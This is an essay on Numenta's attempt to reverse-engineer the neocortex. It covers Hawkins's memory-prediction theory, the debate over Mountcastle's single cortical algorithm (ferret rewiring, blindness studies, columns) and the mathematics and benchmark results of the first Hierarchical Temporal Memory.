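# Numenta's reverse-engineering of the neocortex, and how it differs from emulating the brain

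## Three ways to use the brain in building intelligent machines

Numenta is a California company that studies the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and tries to write software that learns by the same principles. Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded it in 2005 with the executive Donna Dubinsky and the researcher Dileep George. Its main product is a family of learning algorithms called Hierarchical Temporal Memory, or HTM. The same programme later produced the Thousand Brains Theory, an account of how the brain learns objects through movement, and Monty, an open-source system that implements the theory.

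Hawkins had been trying to work out what a machine must take from the brain to be intelligent since about 1980, long before Numenta existed. People who want to build such machines have answered, roughly, "nothing", "the principles the brain works by" or "everything".

Those who answer "nothing" ignore the brain. They treat sight, language or planning as engineering problems and judge a solution by its results. *On Intelligence* (2004), which Hawkins wrote with the science journalist Blakeslee, describes his encounter with this view at the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where researchers thought that studying brains would only limit their thinking. They had a decent argument that engineers need not copy how evolved brains think, just as they did not have to copy how animals fly or walk. Aircraft fly on fixed wings, and wheels beat legs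 on flat ground although evolution never produced them.

Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, belongs here too, even though it trains networks of artificial "neurons", because Hawkins argues that similar parts reveal very little about the whole. In 2004 he compared the small three-layer networks of the 1980s to three transistors wired together to make an amplifier. The amplifier is useful, but it doesn't show how a computer works, though a computer is also made of transistors. Ten years later he told The Register (2014) that deep learning, however well it might turn out, was "not a brain theory". Angela Guess, writing for the trade site Dataversity, quoted a post in which he and Dubinsky made the same distinction, between "Simple Neural Networks" and "Biological Neural Networks".

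Brain emulation copies the whole brain, reproducing its neurons and connections in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original does. Brain simulation is a broader term for any computer model of neural tissue, including models that reproduce no particular brain and no behaviour. Hawkins raised the idea of emulation mainly to set it aside. In chapter 8 of the book he discusses a forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which tiny robots crawl through a brain, record every synapse and report to a supercomputer that then becomes a copy of the person. Hawkins writes that working out the neocortical algorithm and building it from scratch is "one thing", and that scanning and replicating a living brain's "zillions of operational details" is "something completely different". He doubted that anyone would ever copy a mind, which he thought would take a record of the whole nervous system and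 the body, and an understanding of how all of it works. People who favour emulation reject that last condition, which matters because the main attraction of copying a brain is that you might not have to understand it first.

Numenta's strategy of extracting principles lies between these two. Its researchers study the anatomy and physiology of the neocortex, work out what computation the tissue might be performing, and write software that does the same computation without reproducing the tissue. Hawkins wanted to use the biology "as a constraint and as a guide" while treating intelligence as a computational problem. insideBIGDATA's *The Importance of Brain Theory in True Machine Intelligence* (2016) describes the same plan of reverse engineering the brain, finding its core principles, and implementing them in software and hardware.

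All this assumes that there are principles to find, and not too many of them. Neuroscientists do not agree on what understanding the brain would mean. Bannai and Chuang (2025), in *The Redwood Center gets its twentieth ring*, list some candidates: knowing the exact electrochemical pathways behind a task, predicting how neurons will respond to a stimulus, or explaining complicated observations with simple principles. Hawkins firmly favours simple principles. He imagines alien archaeologists on an Earth without people, who catalogue every fragment of asphalt and every fallen signpost but cannot explain them until one guesses that the inhabitants could not teleport and had to travel. Most of the details then either make sense or turn out to be accidents of local geography. He thinks neuroscience is still cataloguing details without a principle to explain them.

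### The parts of the neocortex

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along a longer fibre, the axon. An axon forms a synapse where it meets another cell's dendrite. The signal is a spike, a brief pulse that is the same whether it started in the eye or the ear. At most synapses, an arriving spike makes the receiving cell more likely to fire, and at inhibitory synapses it makes the cell less likely to fire. Synapses also change with use. In the simplest case, Hebbian learning, the connection between two cells strengthens when both fire at nearly the same time. The brain stores memories through changes like this. About 80% of neocortical neurons are pyramidal cells, which have several thousand synapses each.

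The human neocortex is about 2 millimetres thick and, flattened out, roughly the size of a large dinner napkin. A rat's would be the size of a postage stamp. Hawkins and Blakeslee suggest a stack of six business cards as a model, because the sheet has six layers, which differ in their wiring and in the density and type of their cells. Each square millimetre covers something like 100,000 neurons. In 2004 they put the total at thirty billion, but later counts came out nearer sixteen billion.

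The sheet has a vertical organisation as well. Neurons above and below one another form thin strings, the minicolumns, of around a hundred cells each. A cortical column is a larger patch that contains many minicolumns. Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed the cortical column as the neocortex's repeating working unit, and in 1978 he argued that every part of the sheet performs the same basic operation. Numenta took that premise over whole. (Its papers up to about 2011 say "column" where they mean a minicolumn, which has confused many readers since.)

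Regions are areas of the sheet that specialise, in sight, touch or muscle control. They have no borders visible to the naked eye. They form a hierarchy, in which a region's rank depends on its wiring to other regions, not its position in the skull. In vision, signals from the eye arrive at a region called V1, whose cells each respond to features such as short edges in a tiny part of the scene. Further up, in V4, cells respond to shapes of medium complexity, such as coloured stars. Higher still, some cells stay active for as long as a friend's face is anywhere in view, whatever its size or angle. More signals travel down the hierarchy than up it. When you read aloud, V1 receives more signals from higher regions than from the eye. Hawkins noticed that most neuroscientists knew about this feedback but had no real theory of what it was for.

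### Memory and prediction

His own theory is that the feedback carries predictions. He dates the idea to April 1986, when he was in his office wondering what a brain does when it understands something without acting on it. He imagined that a blue coffee cup he had never seen appeared in the room. He would notice it at once, and to notice that it was new, his brain must in some sense have expected everything else in the room.

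The book develops this with a thought experiment about your front door. If someone moved the knob an inch while you were out, made the door heavier, or made the hinges squeak, you would notice within moments, as you would any of a thousand such changes. The brain can't be checking a stored list of the door's properties, because the list would be endless and neurons are too slow to work through it. Hawkins concludes that every region of the neocortex continually predicts its next input, in parallel and mostly outside awareness. Prediction here means that the neurons an input would excite become active before it arrives. Only wrong predictions draw attention. He also makes the much stronger claim that prediction is the main function of the neocortex and the foundation of intelligence, so that to understand something is to be able to predict it. This theory is called the memory-prediction framework.

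To make predictions, the cortex needs a particular kind of memory. The way people remember a tune shows most of its features. People can recall "Somewhere over the Rainbow" forwards but not backwards, so the memory is a sequence. A few notes are enough to bring back the rest. People also recognise the tune in a key they have never heard it in, so they must have stored the intervals between notes rather than the notes themselves. To predict the next note, the cortex has to combine the stored interval with the note it has just received. If the last note was C and the next interval is a rising major third, it should expect E. The memory is also a hierarchy, in which the same process handles longer and more abstract patterns at higher levels.

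Hawkins treats behaviour as a by-product of prediction. On his account, the cortex first predicts seeing your arm move, and that prediction triggers the motor commands that move it.

One of the book's arguments for memory over computation now looks weak. A neuron takes about five milliseconds to collect its inputs, fire and reset, and a person can tell in half a second whether a photograph has a cat in it, so the signal can pass through a chain of at most a hundred neurons. Hawkins reasoned that no computer, however parallel, could solve such a problem in a hundred steps, so the brain must retrieve answers from memory. Image-recognition networks now do roughly what he ruled out, passing a picture through a hundred or so layers, often fewer, with all the units in a layer working at once. The hundred-step limit constrains any theory of the brain, but it does not show that the cortex retrieves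 answers from memory.

Hawkins credits the idea of prediction to D. M. MacKay, who in 1956 wanted intelligent machines to have an internal mechanism for matching what they received, and to several neuroscientists after him. He thought his way of combining these ideas was new, and he called it incomplete. Goertzel (2004), in *On Biological and Digital Intelligence*, agreed with nearly all of Hawkins's theory but complained about what was missing. For instance, a brain could make any number of predictions at a given moment, and Hawkins's book does not really cover how it picks among them.

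### What the recipe leaves out

If intelligence is prediction from a cortex-like memory, an intelligent machine needs to copy little from the brain. In chapter 8, Hawkins proposes giving the machine a set of senses, which need not be human ones, and a hierarchical memory that works on the same principles as the cortex. People would then train it much as they teach children, without programming in rules or facts. He writes that "the rest is optional", which covers hunger, fear, ambition, a humanlike body and most of the older parts of the brain. His example is a car with cameras, microphones and perhaps radar, whose memory learns about traffic from experience on the road. The makers could then freeze the memory and copy it into every car, or let each car go on learning.

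Hawkins calls himself a "neocortical chauvinist". He answers the objection that the cortex cannot work without the regions it connects to by saying that he is not trying to build a human. That seems a fair reason to leave out hunger, but a weaker one for leaving out the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex, or the hippocampus, which is central to forming new memories. The book gives both important roles in intelligence, so what a machine needs is less clear than the recipe suggests.

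The hardware estimates in the same chapter show more clearly what extraction lets an engineer leave out. Hawkins assumes 32 trillion synapses with two bits each, enough for four possible strengths. That comes to 8 trillion bytes, which would have filled eighty hard drives in 2004 and fits on one today. Wiring is the harder problem, because a cortical cell may connect to five or ten thousand others and a silicon chip has no room for that many separate wires. Since electrical signals travel much faster than spikes, he proposes sharing wires, as a telephone network does. Someone emulating a brain could not simply assume that four strengths per synapse were enough, but would have to show that the copy still behaved like the original.

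The weak point of the whole strategy is deciding how much of the brain's detail can safely be left out, and Goertzel saw this in the month he read Hawkins's book. Hawkins writes as if programmers can carry the brain's algorithm over to a computer more or less unchanged. Goertzel suspected that the brain's algorithms are fitted so closely to neurons that efficient software would need entirely different ones, with only the broad concepts in common. He also mentions Eric Baum, whose book *What Is Thought?* argues that evolution has built a vast store of implicit knowledge about the world into human genes, and that no program will reach human level without something like it. If Baum is right, extracting a general learning principle from the brain is not enough.

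The standard model of a neuron adds up its inputs, but Bannai and Chuang report substantial evidence that dendrites can also multiply them. Anatomy alone will not reveal whether this is part of how the cortex computes or a quirk of living cells. Bruno Olshausen, who worked at Hawkins's first institute and now directs its successor at Berkeley, told them that machines face a different set of problems from brains and that engineers should "acknowledge the differences up front". Numenta was confident early on that its principles could be used without reference to the biology, and in one of its first HTM papers it assured readers that they could use the technology without knowing how it mapped onto the brain.

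### From a rejected application to a non-profit

Hawkins graduated in engineering from Cornell in 1979 and joined Intel. That autumn he read an article in which Francis Crick complained that brain science had no broad framework of ideas. Intel turned down his proposal for a brain research group, and MIT rejected his application in 1981. He later studied biophysics as a graduate student at Berkeley, then made his name in handheld computers. In 2002 he founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in Menlo Park, in April according to the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience's *History* and in August according to his own book. There he and George developed the first Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM) model, which became the basis of Numenta in February 2005. That July the institute passed to the University of California, Berkeley, as a gift. Numenta released new learning algorithms in 2010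 and described them again in a revised white paper, *Hierarchical Temporal Memory including HTM Cortical Learning Algorithms* (2011). People now usually mean these algorithms when they refer to HTM. The Thousand Brains Project's retrospective, *The Legend of Monty* (2025), dates work on the project to 2021. Numenta published the code in November 2024, with some of the funding coming from the Gates Foundation. Numenta (2025) announced on 7 January 2025 that the project had become an independent non-profit under Viviane Clay, with seven other full-time staff and Hawkins as research adviser. The company kept the work of applying what it had learned from neuroscience to deep learning.

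## The premise that one algorithm repeats across the neocortex

Numenta's small team can hope to reverse-engineer the neocortex only if most of it works the same way. If sight, speech and movement each ran on special circuitry, the team would have to work out dozens of mechanisms, and getting one right would tell them little about the next. Hawkins is confident that there is a single mechanism because of Vernon Mountcastle's 1978 essay, *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function*.

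### What Mountcastle argued

Mountcastle started from how the tissue looks. The region that handles sound has the same six layers, the same types of cell and much the same connections between them as the regions for touch, muscle control or language. The differences are often so slight that trained anatomists disagree about them. He proposed that tissue that looks the same does the same job, performing one operation on whatever signals arrive. A region is visual or motor because of where its signals come from and where it sends them, so there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". Genes determine which regions connect to which.

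Hawkins and Blakeslee turn this into the claim that every region runs "a single powerful algorithm". Mountcastle was more careful. As Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out, he wrote only that the "processing function" of the cortex's modules was similar everywhere. He also denied any link with Karl Lashley's idea of equipotentiality, roughly that one part of the cortex can stand in for another. By 1997 he had retreated further, to a much weaker claim than Hawkins needs. In *The columnar organization of the neocortex* he allowed that modules in different large areas could differ in their cells, wiring and even mode of processing, and he claimed a basic similarity of design only within each area.

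Nobody disputes that areas of the neocortex differ in detail. Hawkins and Blakeslee list differences in thickness, cell density, the mix of cell types and the length of horizontal connections, and note that the visual region V1 has extra divisions in one layer. They compare the anatomists who catalogue these differences to naturalists who spent their careers telling near-identical mice apart, until Darwin asked why species were so alike. Researchers recently sorted human cortical cells by their active genes and found the same broad classes in every area they sampled, but the proportions varied considerably, and V1 stood out most.

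Mountcastle thought that areas look slightly different because they have different connections, not because they do different things. This is plausible, but it can account for almost any anatomical difference, so examining more tissue won't settle the matter. A better test is to change a region's connections and see what it does.

### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's group did this with newborn ferrets, whose wiring between the thalamus and the cortex is incomplete. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, which other researchers had developed in hamsters. Without operating on the cortex itself, the surgeons damaged the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eye then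 grew into the vacant auditory relay, which passed visual signals on to the primary auditory cortex, A1.

In the adult ferrets, cells in A1 responded to edges at particular orientations. Cells that preferred the same orientation were grouped in patches, as in V1, and the horizontal connections within A1 had come to resemble V1's. The group then trained ferrets, rewired on one side of the brain, to respond differently to lights and sounds. When the experimenters destroyed the normal visual relay on that side, the animals could still detect the lights. When they destroyed the rewired A1, the animals mostly could not, although they still detected sounds.

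Hawkins and Blakeslee conclude that these ferrets see with tissue that normally processes sound. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept the results but deny that cortex takes on a new function at any age. The ferrets had to detect a light, not judge its orientation, so the experiment does not show that the new orientation map was useful to them. Makin and Krakauer prefer an explanation that Sur's group had itself suggested, in which primary sensory areas all perform similar basic operations on whatever signals they receive, so A1 was already suited to processing visual input.

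Makin and Krakauer offer this as an argument against a flexible cortex, but it is very close to what Mountcastle proposed, though it covers a narrower range of cortex. A1 and V1 both take their main input from the thalamus into layer 4, amplify it through local loops of excitatory cells and sharpen it with lateral inhibition. Prefrontal cortex, which is central to planning, does not share these features, and Makin and Krakauer say it is an open question whether visual signals sent there would have had the same effect. Hawkins and Blakeslee also cite experiments in which pieces of rat visual cortex, transplanted around birth into the region for touch, grew up to process touch, but these too exchange one sense for another. The experiments are good evidence that the primary senses share an operation, but they provide little evidence about language or reasoning, which a claim about intelligence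 must cover.

### Blind people and Braille

People blind from birth offer a natural version of the experiment. Brain scans show activity in their visual cortex when they read Braille, and Hawkins and Blakeslee take this to mean that cortex deprived of one input looks for another. There is also some causal evidence. When researchers disrupted the back of the brain with magnetic pulses, blind readers made twice as many Braille errors as they did with pulses fired into the air.

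Makin and Krakauer find this result suspicious, because pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the region that controls and feels the reading hand. A region that only assisted with touch should not matter more than the touch region itself. Repeated pulses also spread beyond their target. In a later study, pulses over V1 impaired blind people's handling of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have been unrelated to touch.

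Later work has mostly located the non-visual activity in higher visual areas, which respond a little to touch and sound in sighted people too. These areas seem to keep their functions. One that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people to hand shapes they feel. Sighted people who learn Braille by touch use the same word area for it as for print. Children born with dense cataracts, some as old as twelve when surgeons removed them, could see something immediately and were fooled by ordinary visual illusions. That would be hard to explain if touch and hearing had taken over their visual cortex.

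Other evidence complicates this. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, deafened three young ferrets with a toxic drug and later recorded from 132 neurons in their core auditory cortex. Touch activated 72% of them, against 1% in ferrets that could hear. So another sense can reach a primary area on a large scale, at least in these three animals. It is less clear whether the animals use this input. When researchers switched off A1 in deaf cats by cooling it, the cats' sight did not suffer, although cooling certain higher auditory areas made them worse at locating things by eye.

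This evidence weakens Hawkins's comparison of the map of the cortex to a map of nations that could easily have turned out differently. It is less of a problem for the single algorithm, because areas that ran the same algorithm but had different inborn connections would also settle into much the same jobs in everyone, whichever sense supplied the input. Makin and Krakauer think an area's internal structure matters as well as its connections, and studies of blind people cannot easily separate the two.

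### Columns and canonical circuits

Mountcastle tied his common operation to a physical unit. In the 1950s he recorded from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch and found that neurons above and below one another responded to the same kind of stimulus. When he moved the electrode sideways, the response changed abruptly about every half a millimetre. He called these vertical blocks columns. If the whole neocortex consisted of them, understanding one would help explain much of the rest.

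In 2005 the visual neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams marked the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of the cortical column with a review. *The life of the cortical column* quotes its "disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Horton and Adams thought neuroscientists should give up looking for a common building block and describe the circuits of each area separately. If they are right, Numenta's strategy is nearly unworkable, because it relies on not having to study each area separately.

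Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, review the evidence against the column and think that seventy years of better methods have not resolved the difficulties. The column has no visible edges. Mountcastle tried to rescue the idea with the much thinner minicolumn, whose cells he thought connected more strongly vertically than sideways, but later measurements found that about 90% of synapses link to neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre away. Many areas are not columnar in the way he described. In the auditory cortex, for instance, maps of sound features often occupy particular layers rather than running from top to bottom.

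Columns also vary between and within species. Cats and monkeys have columns of cells that prefer the same orientation, while rats and squirrels lack them even though their cells are highly selective for orientation. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lack ocular dominance columns, the stripes of V1 that favour one eye or the other, yet their sight seems unimpaired. I think the squirrels are the most damaging case, because they show that orientation selectivity doesn't depend on columns. A common algorithm could still exist, but in the connections between cells rather than in vertical blocks.

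Researchers who still want a common unit have moved to the "canonical microcircuit", a pattern of connections between types of neuron, with no edges to find. In the version Haueis and Margulies describe, which comes from V1 in cats, the thalamus sends a weak signal to layer 4, which passes it to layers 2 and 3. Layers 2 and 3 exchange signals with layer 5, which drives layer 6 and structures below the cortex. Nobody yet knows whether all mammals share this circuit.

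Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, asked whether the search for one circuit was misguided. After nearly four decades, neuroscientists had reached no consensus that such a circuit existed, anatomically or functionally, and there was little evidence that a uniform design could explain everything the cortex does. They drew a comparison with deep learning, which could recognise speech and images but had made little progress on reasoning or language.

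The comparison is weaker now, because today's language models are stacks of near-identical layers and they handle both. This removes one reason for thinking that a uniform cortex couldn't do the job, though it doesn't show that the cortex is uniform. The biological half of the argument has held up better. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* (2025) still treats how far cortical circuits follow one pattern as an open question, and *Whole-Brain Evaluation of Cortical Microconnectomes* (2023) describes circuits that look roughly similar across the cortex, although each region has its own profile of connections.

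Some recent findings support Mountcastle's idea. Powell, Hein and colleagues (2024), in *Common modular architecture across diverse cortical areas in early development*, imaged spontaneous activity in three-week-old ferrets, a week or two before their eyes and ears open. They compared the primary areas for sight, hearing and touch with two association areas, one of them prefrontal. In all five, activity came in patches a few hundred micrometres wide, repeating every 0.83 to 0.92 millimetres on average. The patches were most distinct in the visual area and least distinct in the touch area, but their layout was very similar in all five. With four to six animals per area, this is decent evidence that the areas start from a similar structure and specialise later, but it doesn't show how far they diverge.

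Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues (2024), in *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power across the primate cortex*, reported a pattern shared by areas of the adult cortex. Fast electrical rhythms are strongest in the upper layers and slower ones in the deep layers, and their strengths cross near layer 4. Mackey and colleagues looked for the pattern in three areas and argued that it was not general. Major, Abdaltawab and colleagues (2025), in *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif across independent studies*, reanalysed Mackey's recordings and found the pattern in 66% of them by hand and 78% with improved software, compared with 61% and 80% in their own data from 14 areas. The pattern looks real and widespread, but "ubiquitous" is too strong when at least a third of the recordings lack it on inspection by hand. One would expect shared wiring to produce a shared rhythm,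 but circuits with similar wiring could still compute different things.

### Birds, and the "old brain"

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins adds an argument from evolution. The human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which he thinks was too little time for many new mechanisms to evolve but plenty of time to make more copies of one. He calls the neocortex the "new brain" and everything else the "old brain", and holds that only the new brain matters for intelligence. He says a crocodile lives a complex life without a proper neocortex but has nothing like human intelligence.

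Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like artificial intelligence and shares much of Hawkins's outlook, disagrees with him about which parts of the brain produce intelligence. Birds and reptiles have a pallium, a structure closely related to the neocortex, and in birds it is well developed. New Caledonian crows make tools without a six-layered cortex. Byrnes cites a comparison by Tegan McCaslin, who found no obvious difference in intelligence between birds and primates with equal numbers of neurons in the pallium and the neocortex, respectively. The cerebellum and the thalamus also expanded massively in human evolution, along with the neocortex. Byrnes thinks the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, contribute to human thought as well.

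Byrnes therefore divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. The first group is the neocortex or pallium, the hippocampus, the amygdala and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. The second is the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply drives. This keeps Hawkins's main idea that intelligence comes from a general learning system, but gives up the claim that the system is new or confined to mammals.

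The evidence from birds suggests that the six layers are one way of packing the circuit and that software need not reproduce them, which helps anyone trying to extract principles. But some of what Numenta's researchers find in the layers may only reflect how mammals arrange their cells. *The fractal brain* (2022) reports that birds seem to have column-like structures in two parts of the pallium, so their arrangement may not be completely different from that of mammals.

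### If the neocortex is only partly uniform

Byrnes also takes a middle position on uniformity. He thinks that, to a first approximation, the whole neocortex runs one general learning algorithm, with settings that vary by area. He compares these settings to hyperparameters, the values a programmer chooses before training a network, such as its size or how fast it learns. Layer thickness would count as a setting, as would the near-absence of layer 4 in some areas. He defended uniformity in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (Byrnes, 2020), a post he now labels as containing mistakes, but he kept the general view in later work. Hawkins holds a similar view. He has said that Mountcastle knew there were variations, and that what matters is how much the regions have in common.

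Byrnes's version seems to fit the evidence better than either extreme, but "settings" is a vague term, since changing enough of them produces a different algorithm. It helps an engineer only if the settings are few enough to find by trial and error or by studying each area.

If cortical areas differ only in the settings of a shared algorithm, Numenta's strategy is still viable but needs extra work. Its researchers could take the algorithm from whichever region neuroscientists understand best and tune it for each task, as engineers already tune neural networks. They could not assume that a version copied from sensory cortex would work well for language, because evolution may have taken a long time to tune the settings language needs. If areas differ in the operation itself, a possibility Mountcastle allowed in 1997, the same research might still produce a useful way of learning from the senses,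 but Hawkins would lose his reason for expecting it to lead to general intelligence.

Doubts about columns matter less for Hierarchical Temporal Memory, which uses minicolumns to organise its simulated cells and would run just as well in software if real minicolumns had no distinct boundaries. They matter more for Numenta's later theory, in which each cortical column learns models of whole objects, because the column then has to be a working unit and not just a convenient way to group cells.

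## The first version, which grouped patterns by their order in time

If the whole neocortex runs one algorithm, a programmer only has to write it once and copy it. Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George designed the first HTM on that basis between 2005 and 2009, and Numenta called it Zeta 1. It is a tree of identical nodes. Each node learns from the nodes below it and passes its output to the one above. Hawkins's 2004 book had described what the algorithm should do but not how to program it. George, an electrical engineer, realized he could restate the theory in Bayesian terms, as a calculation of how likely each explanation is given the evidence. He developed the idea in his Stanford doctoral thesis, *How the brain might work* (2008).

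### What a node learns

A node at the bottom of a vision network receives a small patch of the image. *Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Hawkins and George, 2007) gives the example of a patch of ten by ten black or white pixels, which could show 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. No computer could store them all, so the node keeps the fifty or hundred most common ones and measures how close each new input is to each of them. These stored patterns are called coincidences because each records things that occur together.

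The node then counts how often each coincidence comes right after each of the others, and a clustering algorithm uses these counts to group coincidences that tend to follow one another. The node outputs a score for each group. One level up, a coincidence is a combination of groups from the nodes below, such as group 5 in one node and group 3 in another.

Grouping patterns by their order in time can link views of the same thing that look completely different. If a thin vertical line moves one pixel to the right, it has no pixels in common with its earlier position, so a program that compares pixels will treat the two patterns as unrelated. But the patterns follow each other whenever a line drifts across the patch. Maltoni (2011), in *Pattern Recognition by Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, rewrote the system from scratch at the University of Bologna and trained it on moving line drawings. One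 of his bottom-level nodes, which saw four by four pixels, stored 133 coincidences and sorted them into 14 groups. Without being programmed with any of these categories, it put horizontal bars at different heights in one group, vertical bars in another, and different types of corner in four others.

Hawkins and George apply the same idea to whole objects. The inside of a watermelon looks nothing like the outside, but someone who turns a cut watermelon over in their hands sees a continuous series of views from one to the other. They acknowledge that a network that has seen many insides and outsides only separately may never learn to group them. The network also can't learn the category "fruit" from order in time, because an apple doesn't turn into an orange as someone looks at it. In such cases a person has to supply the label at the top of the hierarchy during training.

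### How nodes pass beliefs upwards

A trained network recognises things by belief propagation, a standard method for spreading evidence through a network of linked probabilities. Each child node sends its parent a message, written λ, which lists how well the child's input fits each of its groups. A coincidence c in the parent picks out one group from each child, c₁ and c₂. The parent scores it by multiplying the two entries:

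y(c) = λ₁(c₁) × λ₂(c₂)

The parent then scores each of its own groups, g. It adds up the scores of the coincidences in the group, weighting each by how common it is within that group:

λ(g) = Σ P(c | g) × y(c)

The list of group scores is the message the parent sends to the next level.

Hawkins and George give an example with one child node for vision and one for hearing. The vision node assigns a probability of 80% to a dog and 20% to a cat. The hearing node assigns 80% to a pig's squeal and 20% to a cat's meow. Suppose the parent has stored three coincidences: a dog with a bark, a pig with a squeal and a cat with a meow. The dog scores 0.8 × 0 = 0, the pig scores 0 × 0.8 = 0, and the cat scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The parent chooses the cat, although neither child rated it most likely. If the cat's group also contained a cat with a purr, and the two coincidences were equally common, the group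 would score 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.02, which is still higher than the other scores.

The parent's certainty depends heavily on those zeros. Suppose each child had given 2% to the animal it ruled out, so that the seeing node gave 78% to the dog, 20% to the cat and 2% to the pig, and the hearing node gave 78% to the squeal, 20% to the meow and 2% to a bark. The cat would score 0.04 and the dog and the pig 0.0156 each, so the cat would still be the most likely, but with only 56% of the total. Multiplying also assumes that the children's evidence is independent, which is often false for neighbouring patches of a picture.

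The formulas so far handle a single still image. George and Hawkins (2009), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits*, treat each group as a Markov chain, a set of patterns with a probability for each step from one to the next. A node then keeps a running score for each coincidence within each chain:

αₜ(c, g) = yₜ(c) × Σ P(c | c′, g) × αₜ₋₁(c′, g)

A pattern scores highly in a chain if it matches the current input and if the patterns that usually precede it in that chain scored highly a moment ago. The same pattern can belong to several chains, as a note can belong to many tunes, and it has a separate score in each.

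A parent node also sends each child its expectations about the child's groups, and the child combines them with its own evidence. In the published equations, this feedback never changes what a node sends upwards. It can help to explain an image that the network has already recognised, for instance by picking out which edges belong to the object, but it can't correct a failed recognition. The model falls short of Hawkins's theory here, because the theory makes predictions from above central to perception.

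### What it could recognise

The results George and Hawkins reported in 2009 were more modest than their 2007 claim that HTMs could solve recognition problems "rapidly and accurately, just like humans". Their main test used line drawings in 48 categories, each drawing 32 pixels square. During training, the network saw short films of the drawn objects sliding and changing size. The test images were distorted, noisy versions of the training drawings. A network that used time only at its bottom level got 49% right, and one that also used time at higher levels got 72%. A simple program that matched each image to the most similar training example got 35%. Since the two HTM networks differed mainly in their use of time, their scores are the best evidence in the paper that grouping by time helps.

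On Caltech-101, a standard set of photographs, a modified network reached 50% accuracy with 15 training images and 62% with 30. George and Hawkins ran this test mainly to check that their results were in the range of other systems, and they did not tune the network for it. A network trained on more than 10,000 images in only four categories reached 92%.

Most of these tests used still images, so the network used the order of patterns in time to learn but not to recognise images. George and Hawkins also tested sequences of four frames with the line drawings. Using the order of the frames raised accuracy by up to 30% over averaging the network's answers to the separate frames.

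Maltoni's results are more useful for judging the method, because he had no stake in Numenta and compared HTM with other systems. On the line drawings, his basic version got 66.8% and Numenta's own software got 66.3%. His improvements raised the figure to 71%, while LeNet5, an early convolutional network, got 21%. On USPS, a standard set of handwritten digits, HTM got 95.6% and LeNet5 got 96.4%. An HTM whose nodes looked at overlapping patches reached 97.1%, but it took nearly six hours to train, against 37 minutes for LeNet5, and used about 80 times as much memory. Zeta 1 coped well with shifted and distorted copies of a few clean drawings, the problem Numenta had chosen for it, but was roughly level with the other systems on ordinary handwriting.

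### Fitting the equations to six layers

George and Hawkins wanted more than a working program, so they wrote the equations as a circuit of simple neuron-like units and looked for a place in the neocortex for each unit.

Layer 4 receives most of the signals from below, so they assigned it to detect coincidences. They placed the sequence memory in layers 2 and 3 because cells there send axons several millimetres sideways within those layers, and these could link one pattern to the next. Some cells in these layers also send the group scores up to the next region. Layer 5 adds up the evidence for each coincidence across all its sequences. Layer 6, a main source of feedback connections, computes the messages for the regions below. Layer 1 contains few cell bodies and serves as a broadcast channel for feedback from above and for timing signals. Each vertical strip of cells through the layers,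 which they compare to a minicolumn, represents one coincidence.

Some of the anatomy fits well. Feedback connections generally avoid layer 4, as they should if that layer only scores the current input. Experiments on the visual cortex of cats found that when signals from below and from the side reached a cell together, it responded more strongly than the sum of its responses to each alone, which is at least roughly the multiplication in the equations. Other parts of the circuit were guesses. It requires two kinds of cell in layers 2 and 3, one of which never receives feedback, and nobody had looked for them. It also requires cells in the thalamus that time the gap between notes. George and Hawkins asked several anatomists and found no record of anyone recording from such cells.

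George and Hawkins also tested the network on an illusion called the Kanizsa square, in which four discs, each with a wedge cut out, make people see the edges of a square that isn't there. Some neurons in monkey V1 respond to these missing edges. After training on four kinds of object and on complete rectangles, the network classified a Kanizsa square as a rectangle, and a node covering an empty part of the image received feedback predicting an edge. A corrupted version of the figure produced a weaker effect, as it does in monkeys. This is a nice demonstration, though any network that sends its conclusion back to lower levels should do something similar.

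They acknowledged that the mapping isn't unique. A cell assigned to layer 4 could do the same computation in layer 3, and other circuits would satisfy the same equations. So the mapping shows that the cortex may have suitable wiring for belief propagation, but not that it does belief propagation.

### Why Numenta replaced it

In the preface to its 2011 white paper, Numenta announced that its new algorithms "replace our first generation algorithms, called Zeta 1", but did not explain why. The most likely reasons are in the list of omissions George and Hawkins published in 2009. The software used tables of probabilities and did not simulate neurons. George and Hawkins proposed how neurons in a brain might do the same calculations, but the neurons they described were simple units that left out almost everything known about dendrites. The model had no inhibitory cells, and they did not explain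 how synapses could learn the tables.

The most important omission was sparse activity. In the cortex, only a small share of cells is active at any moment, but each pattern of activity involves many cells. A node in the 2009 model treats its coincidences as competing hypotheses, only one of which can be true. George and Hawkins said that nodes facing rich data would need internal sparse representations, and reported some recent progress on this. A year later, Numenta's new algorithms were based on sparse representations, and the company wrote that its memory mechanisms "wouldn't work otherwise".

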